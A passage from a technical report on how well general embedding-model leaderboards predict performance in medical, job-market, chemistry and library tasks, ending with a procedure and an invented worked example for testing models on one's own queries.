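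Even so, after extra training, nomic-embed-text-v1.5 went from last place to first on single paragraphs, with a score of 0.54. BERT, a model from 2018, scored 0.42, narrowly beating every embedding model that had no extra training. It also beat Legal-BERT, which was pretrained on legal text, on every measure. A firm with thousands of its own labelled examples has reason to train several candidates before ruling any out, because a general or legal ranking from before training may not hold afterwards.

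## Medical, job-market and other specialised text

Several studies have found that general embedding models beat medical ones on medical text, but most of the medical models that lost were old language models that had not been trained to compare texts. These results are therefore weak evidence that a hospital should choose a model from a general leaderboard. On job-market text, small specialised models beat general ones many times their size.

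### Clinical trials and hospital notes

Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine*, released a medical embedding model called MedTE and a benchmark of 51 tasks: 15 for classification and 12 each for clustering, pair classification and retrieval. The texts come from research abstracts, preprints, clinical-trial registrations, Wikipedia, medical exams and MIMIC-IV, a collection of anonymised hospital records. The comparison covers 17 models, none with more than about 137 million parameters, so it leaves out the much larger models at the top of MTEB.

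The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, for eight of the models.

| Model | Type | Clinical trials | Hospital notes | PubMed abstracts | medRxiv preprints | Wikipedia | All 51 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedTE | Medical | 81 | 61 | 87 | 74 | 45 | 57.8 |
| MedEmbed | Medical | 69 | 55 | 89 | 77 | 44 | 53.9 |
| GTE-Base | General | 72 | 53 | 90 | 78 | 43 | 52.9 |
| MPNet | General | 67 | 51 | 86 | 69 | 45 | 51.4 |
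| Nomic Embed v1 | General | 67 | 57 | 88 | 82 | 39 | 51.1 |
| MiniLM-L6 | General | 64 | 55 | 82 | 68 | 41 | 50.1 |
| BERT | General | 37 | 42 | 51 | 13 | 26 | 36.2 |
| Bio-ClinicalBERT | Medical | 37 | 43 | 47 | 6 | 23 | 34.9 |

The seven general models trained to compare texts all scored lower on hospital notes than on clinical trials, by 9 to 19 points. MedTE dropped by 20 points, so these results don't show that general models have a particular problem with hospital notes. The two sources may also have different mixes of tasks, and having more clustering tasks tends to lower a source's average whatever the text.

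The order of the models changed too. Nomic Embed was in the lower half of the seven on clinical trials but second only to MedTE on hospital notes, ahead of every other medical model. Across the seven, rho between the two sources is about −0.05, though this is imprecise because there are few models and their rounded scores are close together. Still, picking GTE-Base, the best of the seven on clinical trials, would lose 4 points on hospital notes. These differences are not visible in the overall average. MedEmbed ranks second across all 51 tasks, but on hospital notes it only ties with MiniLM-L6, which has about a fifth as many parameters.

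Part of MedTE's lead probably comes from training on text from the same sources as the benchmark. Its training data included about 311,000 text pairs from MIMIC-IV, each matching a patient's recent history with the main complaint, and about 379,000 pairs from the clinical-trial registry. Khodadad and colleagues removed the benchmark's own examples, but training on other text from the same collections still gave MedTE the kind of advantage a model gets from a benchmark's training split.

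MedTE is GTE-Base with further training on medical text, so comparing the two shows the effect of that training. It raised scores by 9 points on clinical trials and 8 on hospital notes, but lowered them by 3 on PubMed abstracts and 4 on medRxiv preprints, even though MedTE had also trained on both of those sources.

Most of the retrieval tasks also differ from a real search. In these tasks, the language model GPT-4o reworded a sentence and the embedding model had to find the original, which is different from finding a passage that answers a doctor's question.

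### A near-perfect score in cardiology

Results for a narrower model show how much the choice of test can matter. In *CardioEmbed*, Young and Matthews (2025) trained Qwen3-Embedding-8B further on sentences from seven cardiology textbooks. The resulting model ranked the right sentence first in 99.6% of cases on their cardiology test, compared with 93.8% for the original Qwen3 model, 92.3% for GTE-Base, 91.6% for MedEmbed and 83.7% for MedTE.

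The test is very close to the training data. Young and Matthews had language models paraphrase textbook sentences, then trained CardioEmbed to match each sentence with its paraphrase. The 6,259 test pairs come from the same seven books. CardioEmbed had therefore already trained on about 106,000 examples of the same task, drawn from text by the same authors and presumably often from the same pages. Two general models exceeded 90% without any cardiology training, so the task is also easy. CardioEmbed's score of 99.6% is little evidence of how well it would find an answer to a cardiologist's question or search a ward's notes.

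On two other datasets, CardioEmbed scored below the BM25 results reported in the BEIR paper. Its nDCG@10 was 0.61 on SciFact, compared with 0.665 for BM25, and 0.20 on NFCorpus, a collection about nutrition and medicine, compared with 0.325. Young and Matthews describe the NFCorpus result as an expected loss from specialisation, but they give no scores on either dataset for the Qwen3 model before fine-tuning, so the size of that loss is unknown.

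MedTE ranked last of five on this benchmark, though it ranked first on its developers' own. Kanon 2, a legal model, also led on its developer's benchmark but not on one built by others.

### Why clinical models lose to general ones

The best-known result in favour of general models comes from Excoffier, Roehr and colleagues (2024), in *Generalist embedding models are better at short-context clinical semantic search*. They took 100 diagnosis descriptions from the codes that US hospitals use for billing and had GPT-3.5 reword each one ten times. Each model had to match the rewordings to the original codes, for example "heart deterioration" to "heart failure". The best general model, jina-embeddings-v2-base-en, was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the best clinical model, ClinicalBERT.

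Excoffier and colleagues suggest that the clinical models were trained on too little varied text. They also acknowledge that the type of training matters, and grouping their 19 models by training type suggests that this explains most of the gap.

| Group | Models | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models trained to compare texts | 5 | 79.7% | 74.6–84.0% |
| PubMedBERT with further training on web search | 1 | 78.1% | – |
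| Clinical language models without such training | 9 | 48.9% | 38.2–64.4% |
| General language models without such training | 4 | 42.1% | 31.5–52.1% |

Models in the bottom two groups learned mainly by predicting text, such as words hidden from a sentence. This teaches them a lot about language but doesn't require them to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Contrastive training does, because it shows the model pairs of related texts and adjusts it until their vectors are closer to each other than to those of unrelated texts.

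Without contrastive training, the clinical models did slightly better on average than the general ones. PubMedBERT alone scored 48.9%, and adding training on MS MARCO, a non-medical dataset, raised its score to 78.1%. Excoffier and colleagues count this version as a general model. No clinical model in the study had both medical text and contrastive training throughout, so the study can't show whether a well-trained medical model would lose to a general one.

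The MedTE benchmark has the same divide between models with and without contrastive training. The six models without it average between 34.9 and 38.8 over all 51 tasks, and every other model, medical or general, averages at least 46.0.

Later medical studies show the same pattern. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval*, found that BioBERT and ClinicalBERT did worse than general embedding models. The average cosine between their vectors for different texts was above 0.90, meaning that almost all the vectors pointed in similar directions, which made right answers hard to distinguish from wrong ones. *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (2026) cites another study of health records in which the general model BGE-base beat specialised ones.

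*Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes* (2026) likewise reports disappointing results for BioBERT and ClinicalBERT in a test on aged-care notes. The best model was MedCPT, a biomedical model that, unlike those two, had contrastive training, although the differences between models were not statistically significant. The notes contained slang, shorthand and non-standard abbreviations, which are rare in the research papers and intensive-care records used to train BioBERT and ClinicalBERT.

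### Questions from doctors and nurses

*CURE* (Sheikh, Buades Marcos and colleagues, 2024) is a better guide to medical search because doctors and nurses wrote its 2,000 queries, which cover ten specialties, from dentistry to lung medicine. They also found passages that answered the queries. The collection has 244,600 English passages from research articles, and the queries are available in English, French and Spanish. The table gives nDCG@10 for eight of the 14 retrievers.

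| Model | English queries | French queries |
|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.651 | 0.603 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.598 | 0.559 |
| GTE Multilingual Base | 0.558 | 0.528 |
| multilingual-e5-base | 0.553 | 0.257 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.520 | 0.430 |
| MedEmbed | 0.515 | 0.193 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.484 | 0.428 |
| BM25 | 0.355 | not tested |

MedEmbed, which has both medical and contrastive training, ranked ninth in English, ahead of several general models and behind others. With 2,000 queries and the standard deviation assumed earlier, a lead of about 1.1 points would pass the usual threshold, so MedEmbed is level with text-embedding-3-small and clearly behind the top six. It is almost useless for French queries. Across the 13 embedding models, the English and French rankings agree well (rho = 0.84) and have the same top two, but a French-speaking clinic that chose multilingual-e5-base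 for its English score would have made a poor choice.

In the two pairs of models that can be compared, the model with the higher MTEB score also scored higher on CURE. NV-Embed-v2 leads text-embedding-3-small by ten points on the older English MTEB and by 13 points on CURE. Text-embedding-3-large leads snowflake-arctic-embed-m-v2.0 by 4.5 points on multilingual MTEB retrieval and by 3.9 points on CURE. Two pairs are far too few to calculate a rank correlation.

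CURE has fewer missing labels than most retrieval datasets, because a language model judged a large pool of candidate passages for each query. The model's labels agreed fairly well with those of two people (kappa = 0.69). However, a re-ranking model from the GTE family selected the passages in the pool, which may slightly favour the GTE embedding model. CURE is also not a fair test of MedTE, whose training data included about 242,000 pairs from CURE.

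### Different notes and different queries

Mikkelsen tested whether a ranking of embedding models on one kind of clinical document holds on another. The study compared ten models, plus altered versions of two of them, on three collections of 500 documents: dictated medical notes, published case reports and notes written by a language model. Mikkelsen searched each collection with both keyword and natural-language queries, then measured how much of the variation in scores each factor explained.

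| Factor | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Model | 40.8% |
| Collection | 24.6% |
| Kind of query | 19.2% |
| Model and collection together | 4.0% |
| Model and kind of query together | 2.9% |
| How the documents were split | 0.2% |

Mikkelsen concludes that the clinical setting matters as much as the choice of model and that hospitals should not rely on general leaderboards. The recommendation to test locally is sensible, but most of the setting's effect has no bearing on which model to choose. As in finance, only the interactions can change the order of the models, and the two in the table explain about 7% of the variation. (The 40.8% is somewhat inflated, because the panel includes very weak models that come near the bottom in any setting.)

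Model rankings were stable with natural-language queries, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82 to 0.87. With keyword queries, tau fell to 0.59, so about one pair of models in five changed places. The natural-language queries were mostly the opening sentences of the documents themselves, which made the right document easy to find and explains why BM25 scored 0.999 on the case reports, almost perfect. The study also compares clinical collections only with one another, so it does not directly test MTEB's ranking.

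A model trained on one hospital's records could work well there but poorly at other hospitals. *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models* (2026) warns that its models, trained on four types of document from a single site, may have learned that site's templates as well as the medical content.

### Job titles and skills

Recruitment companies and employment services use embedding models mainly to match short labels. The usual reference list is ESCO, a European classification with about 3,000 occupations and 14,000 skills. Common tasks are:

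- linking a job title in an advertisement to a standard occupation
- linking a skill phrase to the standard name for that skill
- ranking the skills that an occupation needs, or the occupations that need a skill
- finding the skills mentioned in a sentence from an advertisement
- ranking candidates' profiles for a project

Most MTEB texts are sentences or passages, where the surrounding words make the meaning clear. A job title may have only two words, and changing one can change the occupation. "Nursing assistant" and "nursing director" are similar phrases but different occupations. "Caretaker" and "janitor" may be the same occupation, although they share no words. In a list of 14,000 skills, many wrong answers are also close to the right one. Matching jobs with skills differs even more from ordinary similarity tasks, because a vineyard worker needs the skill "harvest grapes" but the two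 phrases don't mean the same thing.

*Unified Work Embeddings* (De Lange, Decorte and Van Hautte, 2025) combines six such tasks in a benchmark called WorkBench. The score is mean average precision (MAP). A query with one right answer scores 1 divided by that answer's rank, so an answer in second place scores 0.5. The table shows MAP multiplied by 100.

| Model | Parameters | Skills for a job | Jobs for a skill | Job titles | Skill names | Similar skills | Skills in a sentence | Average |
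|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UWE (specialised) | 109M | 17.9 | 37.3 | 39.3 | 88.9 | 10.4 | 47.3 | 40.2 |
| ContextMatch (specialised) | 109M | 14.6 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 86.5 | 7.7 | 47.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 8B | 13.8 | 32.7 | 35.3 | 85.7 | 13.0 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 4B | 13.0 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 85.1 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 34.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 308M | 12.6 | 29.9 | 36.7 | 85.1 | 9.3 | 32.7 | 34.4 |
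| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 7B | 11.1 | 29.2 | 35.3 | 83.4 | 12.2 | 25.8 | 32.8 |
| MPNet | 109M | 11.8 | 29.0 | 32.9 | 84.7 | 10.1 | 25.3 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 596M | 11.7 | 28.3 | 30.1 | 81.7 | 10.4 | 30.4 | 32.1 |

UWE, the model introduced in the same paper, beats the best general model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, by 4.4 points with about 1/73 of the parameters. UWE started from MPNet and scores 7.9 points higher, which reflects the combined effect of its job-market training and its changed way of comparing texts. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is far larger than MPNet but scores only 3.5 points higher.

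UWE improves most on MPNet in finding skills in a sentence, where it scores 22 points higher. It gains almost nothing on similar skills, the task closest to ordinary similarity, where Qwen3-Embedding-8B is the best model.

UWE has two advantages in this test. Its developers, who work for TechWolf, a company that specialises in this field, also built the benchmark. They trained UWE on the ESCO skill list, which supplies the answers for three of the six tasks. De Lange and colleagues checked the effect of the ESCO training by matching jobs and skills on two lists that were not in UWE's training data. On O\*NET, the US government's list, UWE led Qwen3-Embedding-8B by 35.1 to 25.7. On Singapore's SkillsFuture list it led by only 19.6 to 17.5. ContextMatch, the other specialised model, was roughly level with Qwen3-Embedding-8B on both. UWE's lead therefore does not come only from its ESCO training,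 but the size of the lead depends on the list.

WorkBench also includes JobBERT-v2, a small model made for job titles. Its published average is 26.8, below every general model, but two of its scores look like errors. It scores 0.4 on finding a job's skills and 0.5 on the reverse, while *WorkRB* (De Lange, Deniz and colleagues, 2026) reports 15.4 and 33.2 for what appear to be the same tests. With those figures, its average would be about 34.7, level with Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

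WorkRB, a larger benchmark by contributors from universities, companies and public bodies, has 13 tasks in up to 28 languages. It includes MELO, a set of 48 datasets for linking national occupation lists to ESCO. The multilingual results compare one general model with one specialised model, again using MAP.

| Task group | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | JobBERT-v3 | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills for an occupation | 6.0 | 9.3 | 2.9 |
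| Occupations for a skill | 14.7 | 20.5 | 6.1 |
| Similar titles or skills | 26.3 | 30.6 | 11.0 |
| Job titles to standard occupations | 12.5 | 25.6 | 2.5 |
| Candidates for a project or search | 50.4 | 43.4 | 27.5 |
| Skill phrases to standard skills | 65.5 | 62.5 | 47.4 |
| Skills in a sentence | 16.9 | 16.6 | 5.5 |
| **Average** | 27.5 | 29.8 | 14.7 |

JobBERT-v3 leads by 2.3 points, mostly because it scores twice as high as the general model at linking job titles. Without job-title linking, its lead would be 0.5 points. The general model is clearly better at ranking candidates, perhaps because profiles and project descriptions are longer and more like ordinary text. A recruitment site that matches both titles and profiles could reasonably use a different model for each.

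The general models kept roughly their MTEB order on WorkBench. Four of them have multilingual MTEB averages available: Qwen3-Embedding-8B (70.6), its 4B version (69.5), its 0.6B version (64.3) and EmbeddingGemma (61.2). Only the last two changed places on WorkBench. But large differences on MTEB can shrink to very little on WorkBench, where e5-mistral-7b-instruct leads MPNet by half a point, compared with almost nine points on the older English MTEB.

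### Chemistry and library records

General models fail on SMILES codes, which are lines of characters that describe a molecule's structure (ethanol is CCO). *ChemTEB* (Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues, 2024) tested 34 models on 35 chemistry datasets, five of which involve matching a substance's name, description or formula with its SMILES code. The best model, text-embedding-3-large, had an F1 score of 0.006 out of 1. A general ranking can't help someone choose a model for this task, because all the models fail at it.

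The other datasets use ordinary English about chemistry, and general models do much better on them. Three models with scientific or chemical pretraining ranked level with BERT or below it overall. Like the clinical models that lost, they had no contrastive training. However, both of ChemTEB's retrieval datasets are chemistry-related parts of BEIR datasets, so its retrieval scores are not independent evidence. Most of the classification datasets come from Wikipedia, which many models have trained on.

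To build SHELF, a benchmark for library work, Bommarito (2026) used almost no existing text and instead had 25 language models write 62,899 documents, each with an assigned subject, genre, level of formality and other features. The benchmark includes sermons about computer networks, so a model that recognises sermons only by their usual religious subject will fail to recognise them.

Results differ greatly by the feature being classified. EmbeddingGemma had the best score, 0.889, for sorting documents into 21 subjects, and a classifier using only weighted word counts came third with 0.869. The best score for sorting them into 133 genres was 0.261. Word counts gave the best result for formality.

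Models might rank differently on SHELF's artificial documents than on real ones, so Bommarito repeated the subject classification on passages from Project Gutenberg books and on real catalogue records. The ranking of 24 models on SHELF correlated with their rankings on the books (rho = 0.87) and the records (rho = 0.77). The scores themselves did not carry over. A word-count classifier trained on SHELF scored 0.88 on other SHELF documents but 0.32 on the books. Correlations based on few models can also be misleading, as the correlation between SHELF's subject and genre rankings was 0.45 after nine models and 0.82 after all 24.

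The next table compares ChemTEB and SHELF scores with averages on the older English MTEB from Muennighoff and colleagues and from Tang and Yang. The ChemTEB figure is the mean over four task types, excluding SMILES matching. SHELF doesn't specify every model version, so the table assumes the usual version where none is given.

| Model | MTEB | ChemTEB | SHELF, subject | SHELF, genre | SHELF, formality |
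|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 64.2 | 58.5 | 86.6 | 20.7 | 55.3 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 62.3 | 60.5 | – | – | – |
| instructor-base | 59.5 | – | 82.0 | 17.9 | 51.7 |
| GTR-T5-large | 58.3 | – | 83.0 | 16.3 | 51.6 |
| MPNet | 57.8 | 59.5 | 84.3 | 14.2 | 46.3 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 56.5 | 55.8 | – | – | – |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 56.3 | 57.3 | 80.2 | 14.8 | 43.7 |
| GTR-T5-base | 56.2 | – | 80.8 | 14.7 | 47.9 |
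| BERT | 38.3 | 40.3 | 79.3 | 14.8 | 59.8 |

Of these seven models, BERT scores lowest on MTEB by a wide margin but highest on formality. Contrastive training may be the reason. It teaches a model to give texts with the same meaning similar vectors, even if one is formal and the other casual, so the model learns to ignore the difference this task tests.

### Where the general ranking held

The table below applies the procedure used for finance. Regret and the average loss from a random pick are both in points.

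| Field and test | Models | Rho with MTEB | Regret | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: MedTE's benchmark | 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Job market: WorkBench | 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Chemistry: ChemTEB | 6 | 0.77 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Libraries: subject | 7 | 0.82 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Libraries: genre | 7 | 0.68 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Libraries: formality | 7 | 0.14 | 4.6 | 8.9 |

The correlations in the first two rows are based on too few models to be reliable. Even with seven models, the 95% interval for a rho of 0.82 runs from 0.18 to 0.97. The correlations for chemistry and library subjects are close to those for finance (0.75) and law (0.79). Excluding BERT again lowers rho, to 0.60 for chemistry and 0.71 for library subjects.

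The general ranking held best on tasks that involved recognising what a text is about, and it failed on formality, which MTEB hardly tests. It ordered the general models fairly well on job-market text, but a buyer who considered only those models would have missed UWE and lost 4.4 points. That loss doesn't appear in the regret column because UWE has no MTEB score.

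## Choosing a model with a test on one's own data

A test on a buyer's own documents can show whether the general ranking holds for their task, which they can't know in advance. When a commenter on RTEB's launch recommended building a private benchmark, Tom Aarsen, one of RTEB's authors, agreed but added that "not everyone has that data ready", according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models*.

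### The procedure

The steps below are for a search system. For classification or clustering, labelled texts take the place of queries and search results.

| Step | Usual mistake | Sign of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the task and the cost of a miss | Using the leaderboard's metric without asking whether it fits | The winner changes with the metric, and nobody can say which metric matters |
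| 2. Draw up a shortlist from the leaderboard | Sorting by the overall average | The chosen models rank much lower in the column for the task |
| 3. Add BM25 and a domain-adapted model | Testing only general embedding models | Nobody knows whether the winner beats keyword search |
| 4. Sample real queries | Writing queries with the documents open | BM25 scores almost perfectly |
| 5. Label the top results of every candidate | Labelling only what the current system retrieves | Almost all of the current system's results have labels, and many of its rivals' results have none |
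| 6. Run each model as its developer intended | Using one set of instructions and one text length for all | A model scores far below its published result on a public dataset |
| 7. Compare the models on the same queries | Looking only at the averages | Dropping a few queries changes the order |
| 8. Keep part of the test unseen | Adjusting settings on the queries that decide the winner | The winner's lead disappears on new queries |

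The choice of metric depends on how much harm it does to miss a relevant document. If a chatbot reads ten passages before it answers, their order may matter little, and recall at 10 is a reasonable choice. For a lawyer who has to find every relevant precedent, recall needs to be measured at 100 results or more. For people who open only the first result or two, nDCG@10 is better. The harm from a miss also determines how large a difference between models is worth paying for.

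For the shortlist, the MTEB software can select tasks by type, domain and language. Sentence Transformers' *Evaluation with MTEB* gives the example of English retrieval tasks in medicine. Ranking models on only the relevant tasks can reveal good ones that have a low overall average. *Leveraging LLMs for Unsupervised Dense Retriever Ranking* (Khramtsova, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 models from the MTEB leaderboard. On the financial questions of FiQA, the best was all-mpnet-base-v2, which ranked 48th overall. It scored 5.1 points higher than UAE-Large-V1, which had the best overall results. But a filtered ranking may be based on only two or three datasets, so it's safer to shortlist about five models, including a cheap one.

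BM25 takes almost no effort to add to the test, and it sometimes scores higher than an embedding model. *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?* (Pereira Barata, 2026) compared it with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on five Dutch datasets, using mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right document's position. BM25 scored higher on news (0.597 to 0.563) and on public tenders (0.501 to 0.443).

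The best source of queries is a random sample from the search log, including failed searches. If there is no log, future users can write down questions as they come up at work, before they look at any documents. People who write a query while reading the answer tend to borrow its words, which gives BM25 an unrealistic advantage.

For each query, annotators should judge the top ten results from every candidate model in one shuffled list that doesn't show which model returned each result. If someone proposes another model later, its unlabelled results need labels too, or the comparison will be biased against it.

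The MTEB software can also help run the models. Its maintainers recommend loading a model with its mteb.get_model function because, according to Sentence Transformers, results can otherwise vary with prompts and other settings. A quick check is to run the model on one public dataset first and compare the score with the published one.

Text length needs a separate check because models ignore any text beyond their maximum input. In *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, quality levelled off once documents were split into pieces of about 32 tokens (words or parts of words), and it collapsed for every model when the pieces were shorter than about 16 tokens. Longer pieces can also lower quality, as they did for Gemini Embedding 2 on Canadian case law, so it's worth trying two or three lengths for each model.

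Comparing models on the same queries requires each model's score on every query. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) is a good template for record-keeping because it stores each system's top results for every query and the exact versions used. A paired bootstrap on such records then gives a confidence interval for the difference between any two models.

The simplest way to keep part of the test unseen is to set aside about a third of the queries until the end. Cross-validation is useful when queries are scarce because it uses all of them. Pereira Barata divided each dataset's queries into ten parts, chose the best settings on nine, tested them on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test. The same settings came out best all ten times on every dataset, so the choice was stable.

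### A worked example

Suppose a maintenance company wants to help its technicians find past repair reports. It shortlists four general models, A to D in leaderboard order, and adds BM25 and Model E, which is adapted to engineering text. It takes 300 queries from its log, uses 200 for the comparison and sets 100 aside. For the 200 queries, the six systems' top-ten results contain 4,800 different query-document pairs, which take 40 hours to label at 30 seconds each. All the numbers are invented.

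| System | Leaderboard retrieval score | Score on the 200 queries | Points behind Model E (95% interval) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 56.0 | 63.2 | – | $30,000 |
| Model B | 62.5 | 62.0 | 1.2 (−1.6 to 4.0) | $6,000 |
| Model A | 64.0 | 57.2 | 6.0 (2.5 to 9.5) | $40,000 |
| Model D | 58.0 | 56.1 | 7.1 (3.6 to 10.6) | $2,000 |
| Model C | 60.0 | 51.9 | 11.3 (7.4 to 15.2) | $6,000 |
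| BM25 | 45.0 | 48.4 | 14.8 (10.1 to 19.5) | $1,000 |

Model A, the leaderboard's first choice, comes third. It trails Model E by 6 points, and the gap is probably real. The company should ask for stronger evidence than usual because it is making five comparisons with the leader, but even a 99% interval, from 1.4 to 10.6 points, excludes zero. Model B also beats Model A, by 4.8 points, with an interval of 1.5 to 8.1 if the per-query differences have a standard deviation of 24 points.

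The 1.2-point difference between E and B could easily be chance, so the choice should depend on price. E costs $24,000 a year more than B. If the technicians make 100,000 searches a year and each miss wastes $8 of their time, E has to prevent 3,000 more misses a year than B to pay for itself, or 3 per 100 searches.

In the test, Model E put a relevant report in the top ten for 171 of the 200 queries and Model B for 168, a difference of 1.5 per 100. Only E succeeded on ten queries and only B on seven, which gives an interval for the difference of about −2.5 to 5.5 per 100. Model E might still be worth its price, but the best estimate is half the improvement needed to justify it, so the company chooses Model B.

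The company then runs A and B on the 100 unseen queries. B leads by 3.2 points instead of 4.8. Some shrinkage is normal, because a high test score is usually due partly to a lucky choice of queries. If the lead had reversed, the company would have needed more queries before deciding.

Real price differences can be just as large, and speed matters too. In *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, a commercial model had the highest average nDCG@10, 0.638, and the best open model was within 0.09 of it. But the commercial model took 7 to 14 times as long to respond as the open ones and charged for every query. A gain of 0.09 would be worth a lot to the maintenance company, unless its technicians wouldn't accept the slower responses.

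### Is a small private test too noisy?

A test with 200 queries is larger than several of BEIR's datasets. Besides Touché-2020 and TREC-COVID, Kamalloo and colleagues list TREC-NEWS with 57 queries and Signal-1M with 97. BEIR and MTEB each have tens of thousands of queries in total, and BEIR's average is precise because it combines many datasets.

But more public queries don't reduce the error from applying the result to other documents. In the finance comparison, the seven models deviated from the fitted line by about 2.4 points each, so the error in the difference between two models is 2.4 × √2, or about 3.4 points. Under the earlier assumption, a private test of *n* queries has a standard error of 25/√*n* points, which falls below 3.4 points at about 55 queries.

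A buyer can combine the two sources by weighting each according to its precision:

$$\hat D=w\,d_{\text{own}}+(1-w)\,b\,d_{\text{public}},\qquad w=\frac{1/\text{SE}^2}{1/\text{SE}^2+1/3.4^2}$$

Here *d* is one model's lead over another in each test, SE is the private test's standard error, and *b* (0.64 in the finance data) converts public points into domain points.

| Private queries | Standard error, in points | Weight of the private test |
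|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.6 | 27% |
| 50 | 3.5 | 48% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 65% |
| 200 | 1.8 | 79% |
| 500 | 1.1 | 90% |

In the worked example, Model B led Model A by 4.8 points on the company's queries and trailed it by 1.5 on the leaderboard. With a weight of about 80% on the private test, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 4.8 − 0.2 × 0.64 × 1.5, or about 3.6 points in B's favour. The leaderboard result reduces B's lead, but B is still the better choice.

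These weights are rough, because the 3.4 points come from seven models in one field. They also assume that the private test is unbiased. If the company had labelled only BM25's results, using 2,000 queries would have made the wrong answer look more certain. The public ranking deserves more weight when the private test has fewer than about 50 queries, when its queries are invented, or when the model will also be used for tasks the test leaves out. It is also good enough for ruling out weak models. But 200 real queries with labels for every candidate's results deserve more weight than the public ranking when choosing among strong candidates for one known task.

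### Choosing without labels

Khramtsova and colleagues tested six ways of choosing a model without labels in 2023, using 11 dense models and ten BEIR datasets. All 11 models had trained on MS MARCO, and the simplest method ranked them by their MS MARCO scores. The others came from computer vision and machine learning:

- query similarity, which prefers models that place the new queries close to MS MARCO queries
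- corpus similarity, which compares the overall distribution of the vectors for the two document collections
- retrieved-document similarity, which does the same for only the documents that the new queries retrieve
- entropy, which prefers models whose scores suggest little uncertainty about which documents are relevant
- query alteration, which masks some words in each query and prefers models whose scores change little

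None of the other methods ranked the models as well as their MS MARCO scores did. The average Kendall's tau between the predicted and true orders was 0.52 for MS MARCO and 0.14 to 0.25 for the other methods. The top model by MS MARCO score was an average of 6.8 points below the best model for each dataset. The other methods' choices were 6.7 to 8.5 points below the best model, and a random choice would have been 8.5 points below it.

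The study didn't test the strategy of taking the leaderboard's top model, but its scores make this possible. Whichever dataset is left out, Contriever has the highest average on the other nine. Always choosing it would have lost only 1.6 points on average, almost all of them on TREC-COVID. A broad public average was therefore a much better guide than either MS MARCO or the label-free methods. (The paper is inconsistent about one method. Its text has retrieved-document similarity always choosing Contriever, but its table lists the losses of another model, SimLM.)

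Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) use a newer measure, *structure retention*, in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*. They take matched pairs of texts, such as questions and their answers, find the ten nearest neighbours of each text, and measure how much the two sets in each pair overlap. The overlap is high when a model arranges questions and answers in the same way. They correlate this measure with MTEB scores for up to 25 models.

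| Dataset | Pairs | Rho between overlap and score |
|---|---|---|
| Tatoeba, ten languages | Sentences and translations | 0.88 to 0.97 |
| ARCChallenge | Science questions and answers | 0.89 to 0.95 |
| WebFAQ, 12 languages other than English | Web questions and answers | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| SummEval | Documents and summaries | 0.59 to 0.64 |
| WebFAQ, English | Web questions and answers | 0.54 to 0.62 |
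| RTE3, four languages | Statements that contradict each other | −0.23 to 0.49 |

Some of these correlations are very high, but the models varied widely in quality, with multilingual MTEB averages from 35 to 71. Several are English-only, and almost any measure would rank those near the bottom in Finnish or Hindi. That may be why the correlation on WebFAQ is much lower in English.

The method also needs matched pairs, which are already labeled data. A buyer with a thousand questions and their answers can easily test how often each model retrieves the right answer. Measuring the overlap instead might save computing time on a very large collection, because it uses only the pairs. Myntti and colleagues did not compare their measure with choosing the model with the best leaderboard average, so there is no evidence that it leads to a better choice.

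Without a test, using BM25 and an embedding model together is safer than relying on only one of them. Reciprocal rank fusion can combine their rankings. It gives each document 1/(60 + its rank) from each system and adds the two numbers. A document ranked 5th by one system and 6th by the other gets 0.0305, so it places above a document ranked 1st and 20th, which gets 0.0289.

To simulate a buyer without data, Pereira Barata made each choice on four Dutch datasets and applied it to the fifth. A single system chosen this way scored an average of 4.5 points below the best single system for each dataset, and 13.4 points below it in the worst case. An equal mixture of BM25 and Qwen beat the best single system on three datasets and trailed it by about 2 points on the other two. Tuning the mixture on each dataset's own queries added only 0.9 points on average.

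### Tests written by language models

If a buyer has documents but no queries, a language model can write the queries. Khramtsova and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a method called LARMOR. It works as follows:

1. Draw 100 documents at random from the collection and have a language model write ten queries for each.
2. Run every candidate on the 1,000 queries and merge their results into one list per query.
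3. Have the language model label the top 100 documents in each list, and separately put them in order of relevance.
4. Rank the candidates by nDCG@10 on those labels, rank them again by how closely their results match the language model's order, and merge the two rankings.

The table gives results for 47 models on 13 BEIR datasets. Regret is in points, averaged over the datasets.

| Way of choosing | Average tau | Regret |
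|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO score | 0.30 | 16.0 |
| Agreement with the merged results, using real queries | 0.57 | 5.1 |
| Machine-written queries, with only the source document counted as relevant | 0.55 | 5.2 |
| Machine-written queries and labels | 0.59 | 3.1 |
| Full LARMOR method | 0.63 | 2.1 |
| Always UAE-Large-V1, the model with the best BEIR average | – | 2.7 |

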